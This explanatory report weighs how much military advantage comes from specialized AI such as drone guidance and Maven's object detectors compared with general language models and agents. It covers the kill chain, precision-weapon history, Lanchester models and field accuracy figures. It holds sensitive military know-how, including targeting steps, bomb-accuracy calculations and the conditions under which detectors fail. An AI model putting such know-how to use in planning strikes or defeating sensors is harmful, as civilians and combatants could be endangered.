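# Military advantage from specialized AI compared with general AI agents

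## What counts as specialized AI, general AI and military advantage?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles in drone video, steer munitions through jamming, predict engine failures, sift intercepted radio traffic and plan strikes. Much of this software does only one task. In the past few years, militaries have also adopted large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks, such as summarizing reports and writing code. Analysts dispute how much of AI's military value comes from single-task software rather than general systems. The answer affects what governments should buy and the prospects for arms control. If states could get most of what they wanted from single-task systems, they could agree to keep general ones out of their armed forces without losing much military value.

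### From one-task software to agents

Specialized AI, also called narrow AI, is a system that developers build or train for one bounded task. One example is a guidance module that Ukrainian firms sell for small attack drones. If Russian jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot shortly before impact, the module tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), which surveys many kinds of military systems, includes an example of how bounded the training can be. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, trained its targeting algorithm on some 800,000 images.

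Specialized AI can be complex, and it can operate without a person at the controls. Autonomy and generality are separate properties, so a weapon can be highly autonomous and have almost no generality. The German company Helsing let its Centaur software fly a Saab Gripen E fighter in a practice fight against a piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise. Centaur learned air combat by trial and error in simulation and reportedly flew the test without human input. That training does not equip it to plan a supply route.

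A general model is one that users can turn to many tasks without rebuilding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, draws a similar line between AI that performs a variety of tasks and AI for one specific function or domain. The military example is Anthropic's Claude, which until this autumn was the language model inside Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence, targeting and command. People call the most capable current general models frontier models. The line between general and specialized AI is not sharp. The same assessment classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to several other tasks in biology, though many people would call it narrow.

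*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a model as the engine, and a system as one or more models combined with an interface, filters and other parts into something people can use. Armies mostly buy systems, so a single purchase can contain both specialized and general AI.

An AI agent is a general model set up to use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The Singapore document adds that it works with little or no human oversight. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition. They noted that OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process. They prefer to grade systems on dimensions such as autonomy, goal-directed behavior and consistency over time. Grading by degree suits military systems. In March 2026 Palantir, the company that builds Maven,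 published an example in which what it called an agent took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. This is a weak agent if a person does everything else. A strong agent would also send the drone back for another look, compare ways to strike and revise the plan when the target moved.

These examples range from specialized to more general. The most specialized is the detector in a drone, which labels or follows objects in an image. Next comes a platform that joins many detectors, such as Palantir's MetaConstellation, where some models track vehicles in satellite pictures, others search text, and users set rules for automatic alerts. Such a platform handles many tasks, but it isn't general, because its breadth comes from the number of its specialized parts. With a language model added, an analyst can question all those feeds in plain English. With an agent added, the software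 starts to choose the next question itself, and perhaps to act on the answer.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lie beyond all of these. The term broadly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but writers on its military effects disagree about where it begins. Definitions vary within *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The political scientist Sarah Kreps requires autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across several domains, and gives target identification as an example of narrow AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, require AGI to be capable of most economically valuable work. They class chatbots as narrow AI, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026*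 classes the language models behind them as general-purpose. James Fearon, a scholar of war, uses the term for everything from today's machine learning to superintelligence, because people have claimed revolutionary effects for all of it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces the threshold with a score from 0 to 100%, measured against the range of human cognitive abilities.

Official usage is no firmer. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to study systems that approach or achieve AGI and to report by January 31, 2027. It defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The administration has since renamed the Pentagon's AI office the Super Intelligence Office, as *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, November 2026) reports, but the new name doesn't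 indicate what the office's software can do. Military examples of AGI are projections. Kreps, for instance, imagines a system that could trace the domestic consequences of a blockade, or estimate the chance that a crisis escalates through proxies, before leaders commit themselves.

### The kill chain

Much of the argument about military AI concerns the kill chain, the process of finding a target, striking it and checking the result. The US military divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

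Suppose a drone's radar picks up a vehicle-sized object on a forest road. This is the find step, and nobody yet knows whether the object is a missile launcher or a timber truck. In the fix step, operators point other sensors at the object, confirm that it is a launcher, locate it precisely enough for a weapon and estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they keep the launcher under observation as it moves. If the sensors lose it, the operators go back to the fix step or even the find step. In the target step, staff check the launcher against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and make sure that no friendly forces are in the way, and someone with the authority approves the strike. The engage step covers giving the order, transmitting it and firing. In the assess step, staff use sensors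 to check the launcher again and judge whether it needs a second strike.

The find, fix, track and assess steps mostly require sensors and people's time to watch what the sensors record. The target and engage steps require staff work, weapons and decisions. Image software most obviously suits the sensor-heavy steps. As a first guess, general models have more to add in the target step, where staff weigh documents, rules, available forces and an enemy's intentions together. But that step already has specialized software too, such as Maven's algorithm for ranking the aircraft or other assets available for a strike.

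Because the steps in the chain follow one another, a large gain in one part can produce a much smaller gain overall. If the sensor steps take an hour and the decision takes another hour, software that makes the sensor steps ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66. The force is then less than twice as fast, and people making the decision account for 60 of the remaining 66 minutes.

### Engagements, campaigns and decisive advantage

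A faster kill chain helps a force win engagements, which are single fights such as a drone hitting a vehicle or an interceptor stopping a missile. A campaign is a connected series of operations with an objective, such as taking a region or breaking an enemy's air defenses. A side can win most of its engagements and still fail to reach the objective if the enemy replaces its losses or changes its methods. Decisive advantage is a lead big enough for one state to impose its will on a major rival.

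Claims about AI often move from one of these to another. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That figure counts strikes, and to judge whether they won a campaign, we would need to know what the targets were and what Iran could still do the next day. Even winning a campaign against Iran would show little about how a war with China would go.

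The strongest claims concern what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in AI that its holder could turn into lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* is cited in that work, thinks such a lead could overcome even nuclear deterrents. Fearon replies that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is still dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are.

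### The removal test

The labels "specialized" and "general" are so loose that it is better to ask, for each military function, what a force would lose if it removed the general component and kept the specialized ones. Every government that considered signing an agreement to restrict armed forces to specialized AI would face the same question.

An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had brought a tenfold increase in targeting speed and that language models had brought a further fivefold increase. CSIS repeats both figures. The remark leaves unclear whether the gains multiply or add up, which greatly affects how much speed a force would lose by giving up its language models. If the gains multiply, its speed would fall from 50 times the pre-AI level to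 10 times, a loss of four fifths. If they add up, it would fall from 15 times to 10 times, a loss of a third.

Removing the computer vision instead would also remove much of what the language models contribute. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns in them over time. In the extreme case where all of that contribution disappears, speed drops from 50 back to 1. Removing vision then lowers speed by 49 points and removing the language models lowers it by 40, although the two together added only 49. When components complement one another, each can look responsible for most of the result. The removal test therefore measures how much the general part adds to a force that already has the rest, rather than its share of the credit.

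A general model may also contribute to a system before the system reaches the field. CSIS thinks AI agents may write some of Maven's code, though neither the government nor its contractors have said so. An army could remove the language model from such a system and keep all the code the model had written. Removing general models from equipment in use is therefore different from removing them from the process of developing it.

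A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to testing how military systems perform without a general model. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work off Anthropic's models, which it had meant to finish by the end of August. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of BBC reporting, attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems, including Maven. But the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other companies and never tried to do without a general model. The episode is decent evidence that it wants one in these systems.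 How much worse Maven would be without any is still unknown, at least publicly.

Most of the available numbers come from people with a stake in them. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This is a user's loose estimate, and merging ten programs into one is software integration, which may not need general AI. Wood and colleagues had to rely on company marketing for many of their examples and on educated guesses where information was secret. They also complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's claims without scrutiny.

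Independent comparisons also have problems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 people, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. But this compares an exercise with a war, and the result also reflects two decades of progress in ordinary computing. Frontier models probably contributed little to the reduction in staff, since Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Laboratory tests would allow a cleaner comparison, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before deployment often overstate a system's usefulness in practice. Comparisons can also understate usefulness, because a component that a force has never learned to use will look worthless when it is removed.

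### Two starting views

In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) accept that specialized AI is already changing warfare, but they think that systems able to plan, reason and coordinate "may have the greatest potential" to transform security. They argue partly from history that the marine chronometer and the telegraph shifted power between states more than particular weapons did, and that an AI that sped up science in general could have effects on a similar scale. They also see the boundary between specialized and general AI blurring as general systems take over specialized functions. OpenAI sells general models, so the claim deserves close scrutiny, though that interest is not a reason to dismiss it.

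The other view treats military AI as many separate improvements to what armies already have. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to stop thinking of AI as a stand-alone "superweapon" and to look at how it changes existing weapons and support systems, much as the internal combustion engine did. Wood and colleagues go further and would drop the word "AI" from policy debates wherever possible, since a missile seeker and a maintenance scheduler share almost no risks or benefits. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lends this some support. It reproduces a long list of military uses, from target recognition to swarm combat, and notes that many are clearly jobs for machine learning in general rather than language models.

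Both camps compare AI to general-purpose technologies, so they disagree less about whether it will spread through armed forces than about where its largest effects will come from. The blurring that Pruet and colleagues describe could eventually make that question harder to test. For example, if a drone's detector is a cut-down general model, an army that removes the general component may also lose the detector.

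## How much advantage did precision weapons give without general AI?

The removal test is easy to apply to precision weapons, because they had no general model to remove. In the last decades of the 20th century, the United States linked guided bombs and missiles to long-range sensors and computerized command posts. Each guidance system did one job, such as steering a bomb toward a spot of laser light. The results are probably the best historical evidence of how much advantage narrow automation can give a state without general AI.

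### The reconnaissance-strike complex

Soviet officers were the first to argue, from the mid-1970s, that precise munitions, wide-area sensors and computerized command would together change how wars were fought. They called the combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that such technology would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, with effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by CSBA, a defense think tank in Washington, traces the American debate to these Soviet writings.

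The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals, had noticed them by the late 1970s. Its director, Andrew Marshall, recalled in the foreword to CSBA's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) that the United States was laying the groundwork for the revolution at the time. Adamsky's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* argues that the Soviet military saw more clearly what American weapons would do to a battlefield, and that the Pentagon took almost a decade to reach the same view. By 1995, Marshall had told the Senate that long-range precision strike would "come to dominate much of warfare", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution*.

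### Why accuracy saves bombs

Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the shots fall. Suppose a bomb destroys its target if it lands within a distance R. If the shots scatter evenly in all directions along a bell curve, the chance that one bomb succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, P is one half by definition. The chance that n bombs all miss is 0.5 raised to the power n × (R/CEP)². An air force therefore needs at least 3.32 × (CEP/R)² bombs to be 90% sure of destroying the target.

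If R is 10 meters and the CEP is 100 meters, each bomb has a 0.7% chance of landing within R of the target, and the air force needs 333 bombs. With a CEP of 10 meters it needs 4, and with a CEP of 3 meters it needs 1. Because the formula squares the CEP, a tenfold improvement in accuracy reduces the number of bombs needed by about 99%, and with them most of the aircraft and crews that would have carried them.

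Once the CEP falls below about 5.5 meters, one bomb is enough for this target, so better guidance doesn't reduce the number of bombs needed any further. The formula also applies only if the crew aimed at the right target. If they aimed at a decoy, a bomb with a CEP of 3 meters would almost always destroy the decoy instead.

### What happened in 1991

The Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, was the first large test. CNA, a research center that works for the US Navy, calculated that 60% of laser-guided bombs aimed at bridges hit them, compared with fewer than 1 in 14 unguided bombs. At those rates, a 90% chance of at least one hit takes 3 guided bombs or at least 32 unguided ones, so Ogarkov's factor of ten was about right for bridges.

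Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the whole air campaign and found that the Pentagon and its contractors had made overstated and misleading claims about their weapons. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports pilots' accounts that cloud, smoke and even humidity interfered with their sensors, and that they sometimes couldn't tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. On average, aircraft delivered 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed, though contractors had advertised one bomb per target. This was still a war of mass bombing, in which US aircraft dropped, by GAO's reckoning, 85% as much per day as they had on Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

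*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) draws heavily on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study of the bombing's results that the US Air Force commissioned. Biddle reports that the air campaign cost Iraq about 48% of its tanks in and around Kuwait, 30% of its armored troop carriers and just under 60% of its artillery. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than 24% of its tanks. Some 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived to meet the ground attack.

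The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. Most published forecasts of coalition losses had been too high by more than a factor of ten.

### Biddle's objection

Biddle thinks the obvious explanation, technology, is wrong or at least badly incomplete. US Marines attacked with 1960s tanks that lacked thermal sights and modern armor, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, a practiced resident unit simulating Soviet-made T-72 tanks almost always beat visiting units in the latest American tanks.

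Biddle studied the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three US cavalry troops wiped out a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis fought back, but they had made elementary mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles marked each tank's position on the flat desert and didn't stop American rounds, which US crews saw pass through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance. The Iraqi lookouts also gave no warning. When the shooting started, many tank crews seem to have assumed it was another air raid and run for the shelters.

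The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center, had rebuilt this battle in a computer simulation. Biddle compared runs in which the Iraqis corrected their mistakes or the Americans lacked some of their technology.

| Iraqi mistakes | US technology | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions, no warning (as in 1991) | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
| No warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
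| Exposed positions | Thermal sights and air supremacy | About 2 |
| None | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Almost 50 |
| Exposed positions, no warning | Air supremacy | 16 |
| Exposed positions | Air supremacy | 39 |
| Exposed positions, no warning | Neither | 40 |

American forces lost 2 vehicles against the real Iraqi defense, but in simulation a faultless defense destroyed more than 70% of the American force despite the same technology. American skill also mattered, since simulated US troops who arrived strung out instead of together lost more than 25 vehicles even with every other advantage. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between two skilled ones.

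The second half of that conclusion goes further than the runs support. None of them tested a faultless defense against an attacker with old technology, so they don't show how much thermal sights and air supremacy helped against a skilled enemy, only that they weren't enough to keep losses low. The simulated defenders also met a very high standard that few armies reach. A later paper, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997), explains that they performed like US troops in everything except the mistakes programmed into them.

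That paper answers four critics. Biddle reads Thomas Keaney as giving most of the credit to air technology. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness", the coalition's better picture of the battlefield. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone would have been enough, and he thought even a competent defense could not have stopped American tanks at Wadi Al Batin. Biddle replied that the defense there was not competent, since at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only 4 to 11 hits at point-blank range, and that they still knocked out four of the supposedly invulnerable M1A1s.

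Biddle and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were so low, and accepted that its victory was no surprise. On that reading, precision and its supporting technology let the coalition win a likely victory with extraordinarily few losses. That is a large military advantage, but a smaller one than turning a losing side into a winning one.

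If Biddle is right that an army's skill limits what it can achieve with technology, general AI might help in a way that a guided bomb can't, by improving that skill. Posting lookouts and coordinating artillery with tanks depend on training and staff work, and AI agents might make a mediocre staff competent at them. The 1991 evidence doesn't show whether they could.

### Slow copying and unsettled wars

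Other states studied the war closely. China's military concluded that it needed better technology and closer cooperation between its services, but according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), it largely missed Biddle's point about combat skill. CSBA's *Strategy for Staying Ahead* (1999), an essay in the Office of Net Assessment's files, warned that American dominance was unlikely to last, but it lasted quite a while. Soviet officers had invented the theory, yet Russia still dropped mostly unguided bombs on Syria in 2015 and began fitting guidance kits to its bombs in large numbers only in 2023. Guidance kits are fairly easy to copy, but it is much harder to reproduce the satellites, aircraft, communications and trained staff needed to direct the bombs to their targets.

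During those decades of superiority, the United States fought long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Precision reduces the number of bombs needed to hit a known target, but insurgents who live among civilians seldom present one. Strikes that kill bystanders can also help the insurgents recruit, so the number of fighters killed is a poor measure of who is winning. Models of such wars, including the one in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025), have to include collateral damage as well as firepower. Better networks didn't solve the problem either. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) presents the promises American defense leaders made for "network-centric" warfare in the 1990s as a warning to AI enthusiasts.

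This year's war on Iran suggests that adding a general model doesn't remove the limit. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how US Central Command used Claude in Maven to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. John Arquilla, a strategist, nevertheless judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power failed again. He blames a long-standing faith in bombing, which faster targeting would not change.

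### Precision becomes cheap

The biggest change in precision weapons since 1991 is their lower price. Ukrainian attack drones also use narrow automation. Their type of camera guidance has existed since the 1970s in more expensive weapons, according to NDU Press (2026), but companies now mass-produce it for cheap drones.

The CEP formula helps explain why such small weapons work. For a 90% chance of a kill with one shot, R must be about 1.8 times the CEP. A drone with a CEP of 1 meter therefore needs a warhead that is lethal to its target within only 1.8 meters, and a small, cheap aircraft can carry one. Soviet theorists had a separate term for precision strike at short range, the "reconnaissance-fire complex", as *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* notes. A scout drone paired with attack drones gives a platoon something close to it, at least until the enemy finds a countermeasure.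 This fits what Daniels argues in *The "AI RMA"*, that AI will probably complete the old revolution in the near term before it starts a new one.

When precision weapons are cheap, a force can have them in large numbers, and Lanchester's square law describes how much numbers matter. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can see and shoot at the enemy. Suppose R red units each destroy r green units per minute, while G green units each destroy g red ones. Red then shrinks at the rate gG and green at the rate rR. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates to show that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. The law follows from this: the side with the larger product of effectiveness and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also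 spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but green's are three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is greater than 3, and half its force survives.

### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study published in January 2026, relies heavily on the square law. It divides war into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. The study recommends that the US military use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

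ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the RAND study's example of 300 jets fighting 950 cheap drones, with each jet nine times as effective as a drone. The factor of nine comes from the German Me 262 jet's advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, which the RAND team treats as about the most that quality can achieve against a sophisticated rival. Each force's strength is its effectiveness per aircraft multiplied by the square of its numbers, so the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. They may also be the cheaper force. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the jets cost as much as J-20s, 950 such drones would cost the same as about 202 jets.

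Small changes reverse the result, although ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins "every time". The jets would almost draw level if each were ten times as effective as a drone, and they would win at eleven times. If the drones arrive in two waves of 475, the jets destroy both and keep about 200 aircraft. The square law also requires aimed fire. When both sides shoot blindly into an area, a linear law replaces it, as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out, and strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square. The jets' strength is then 2,700 against the drones' 950, and the jets win easily. Greater numbers therefore give the drones an advantage only if they can find the enemy and arrive together.

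The RAND team expects finding targets to stay hard. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would direct decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. They also point out that fusing data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. That is a weaker barrier than it sounds, since a military can find targets with answers that are usually good enough. Their more convincing reason is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have. The team also expects armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, because forward units will still know things that headquarters doesn't.

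These conclusions generously assume that AI stops human brainpower from being a bottleneck in war. The study doesn't estimate how much of each gain requires a general model. Very little of the gain from mass may require one, because an expendable aircraft needs to fly, find targets and shoot, and Helsing's Centaur suggests that specialized software can learn much of that. The need for a general model is less clear for deception. Scheduling decoys around satellite passes is the kind of optimization problem that specialized software already handles, but inventing a false plan that a particular enemy commander will believe, as the Allies did before D-Day, takes a broader understanding of people and events.

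## What do language models add to specialized models in intelligence work?

The RAND team expects targets to stay hard to find, and finding them was the first big job the Pentagon gave to modern AI. Project Maven, which later produced Maven Smart System, began in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It started with computer vision, software that picks out objects in images. Language models came years later, when computer vision was already in regular use, so intelligence work shows fairly well what a general model adds to specialized ones.

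### From labeled images to an analyst's check

A sensor-exploitation model turns raw data from a camera or radar into a list of objects and their locations. To build one, engineers collect thousands of images like those the sensor will produce, and people draw a box around each object of interest and label it. The model predicts where the boxes go, and a training program repeatedly measures the errors and adjusts the model to reduce them. The finished model gives each detection a label, a location and a confidence score. The software shows an analyst the detections that score above a threshold, and the analyst accepts or rejects each one.

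Maven had trouble at almost every step. Manson told The Wire China that the military volunteers who labeled its first images were inconsistent, and that some were so fed up that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone. In Somalia, one of the first places Maven tried its software, the algorithm judged each frame of video separately and often detected an object in one frame but missed it in the next, so the labels flickered. Analysts found this distracting and stopped using the software, Manson says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Maven then sent someone who knew drone analysis to work beside them and tune the display. Eventually the algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen.

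The analyst's check is useful only if the analyst examines the output carefully. GZERO Media (2026) relays Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but came to click "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. A model can do well on one and very poorly on the other, especially when targets are rare.

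Suppose a satellite company divides a region into a million image tiles, and 100 of them contain a missile launcher. A detection model with 95% recall wrongly flags 1% of the empty tiles. It finds 95 launchers but also produces 9,999 false detections. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%, so an analyst has to look at roughly 106 detections for each real launcher.

The model still saves analysts 99% of the work, though it misses five launchers. At 30 seconds a tile, looking at all million tiles would take them 8,333 hours, and looking at only the flagged ones takes 84. But the force can't fire at the detections without checking them. For even half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

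A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a radar model with the same error rates examines only the flagged tiles, and its errors are independent of the first model's, it keeps about 90 of the launchers and only 100 of the false detections, which raises precision to 47%. The gain is much smaller if both models mistake the same grain silos for launchers.

### Accuracy in the field

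Reports of Maven's accuracy seldom say which measure they use. A week into the first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be right, because a model that finds 80% of the objects in view can still make more false detections than correct ones.

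Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same job. In a later comparison, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The analysts were more accurate, but they could not have covered the same area.

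The algorithms did much worse when the landscape changed. Manson told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, because the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognize objects in snow, and they couldn't distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing strikes. The scores began to recover after engineers retrained the algorithms on satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, but this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

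Recognizing targets at sea has been difficult too. Maven began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms can sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. But on a small drone boat with only one camera, sea spray can make the algorithm lose its target.

Some of Maven's best results came from speed. In one case Manson described in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), the software quickly detected a farmer walking across a field that US forces were about to strike. The people watching took about 40 seconds to see the farmer, and the force called off the strike in time. A detector that is worse than an analyst on average can still save a life because it scans the whole scene at once.

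### General models on satellite and radar images

Detectors fail on unfamiliar scenes, so a general model trained on a huge variety of images might do better in the first snow of a war. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) supports this idea with a test of how well different systems counted objects in a collection of images with many unusual categories. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was off by 4.4 objects on average, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.7 and GPT-5.4 by 8.6, while CountGD++, a model built only for counting, was off by 16.7. The study attributes the specialist's result to a mismatch between its training data and the test, much the same problem Maven had in Ukraine.

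General models do less well on overhead images. *OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 9,275 satellite, aerial and radar images. GPT-4o identified the type of land cover 89% of the time, but it correctly drew a box around the one prominent object in a scene only 17% of the time, and managed 4% in scenes with several objects. The best general model scored 70% on the single-object task. No model answered more than 41% of the questions about disaster damage correctly, which suggests that these models would do poorly at assessing strike damage.

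These were mostly older models, and the study included no conventional detector for comparison. Language models tuned for satellite images usually did worse than the general ones. Many of them scored nearly as well when Fu and colleagues removed the images, which suggests that they had learned to guess from the wording of the questions.

*Generalized Small Object Detection* (2026) makes the most direct comparison between vision-language models and detectors, testing both on two standard sets of aerial images. The vision-language models had serious trouble with small, crowded objects. One of them, Rex-Omni, accumulated errors and produced too many false positives. The study's own detector scored about 54 out of 100 on one of the image sets without having trained on it, and 84.9 after training on images from that set. The score is average precision, which combines recall and precision. The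 gain of about 30 points helps explain why Maven's engineers rushed to collect pictures of Russian tanks.

Newer models still miscount objects in images. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) tested GPT-6.1, Gemini 3.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *From Seeing to Reporting*. Given an artificial scene with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly but then gave totals that added up to 188. Using ordinary code to count the listed shapes cut such errors by 71% to 84% for GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5. The fix made little difference in aerial images, because the models left objects out of their lists.

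Radar images look very different from photographs, so they are a harder test of a general model's range. In *SARLANG-1M* (2025), a small general model called LLaVA-1.5 described a radar image as a night scene and the storage tanks in it as "bright lights". After training on captioned radar images, it recognized infrastructure. LLaVA-1.5 is far less capable than today's frontier models, and the example mostly shows that language models need suitable training data too.

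*SAMChat* (2025) took this approach further by training a small language model to recognize surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images. A language model with one job is closer to specialized AI than to a general model. Its developers added 100 civilian images to check whether it was labeling everything as military. The check is sensible but small for a wide-area search. A model that passed all 100 could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, or nearly 30,000 false detections in the million-tile example.

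None of these studies compares a current frontier model with a military detector on the same images, but the evidence favors specialized models for searching large areas. They are also fast. CountGD++ processed 471 images a minute, and at that rate it would process a million tiles in about 35 hours.

A general model might be more useful as a second check, examining only the tiles that a detector has flagged. It learned from different data, so it may make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found some support for this in another task. Comparing GPT-6.1's answers with those of a second, cheaper model caught 61% of its misses, while asking GPT-6.1 again caught only 17%. It is not yet known whether the same holds for images of missile launchers and grain silos.

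### Reading, asking and connecting

In Maven, language models mostly speed up the steps that lead to a decision rather than find the targets, Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. One tool lets analysts upload documents and ask questions about them. Another, as CSIS describes it, helps staff search the policies on what intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

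Language models might save analysts time when they search detections, each of which is a record with a label, a place and a time. For example, an analyst might want to know which air-defense sites received fuel trucks twice in a week and then went quiet. Without a language model, someone has to write a database query, or the analyst has to scroll through a map. With one, the analyst types the question, the model writes the query and ordinary software runs it. This saves the most time when nobody has asked the question before. For questions that come up every day, programmers can write an alert once, and no language model is needed after that.

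Specialized software can also find some patterns. *Raven Sentry* describes an earlier algorithm that helped analysts in Afghanistan by predicting where attacks would take place. Maven was translating captured documents before large language models arrived. General models add the ability to move between such tasks and combine them, for example by reading a captured order and checking it against a month of detections.

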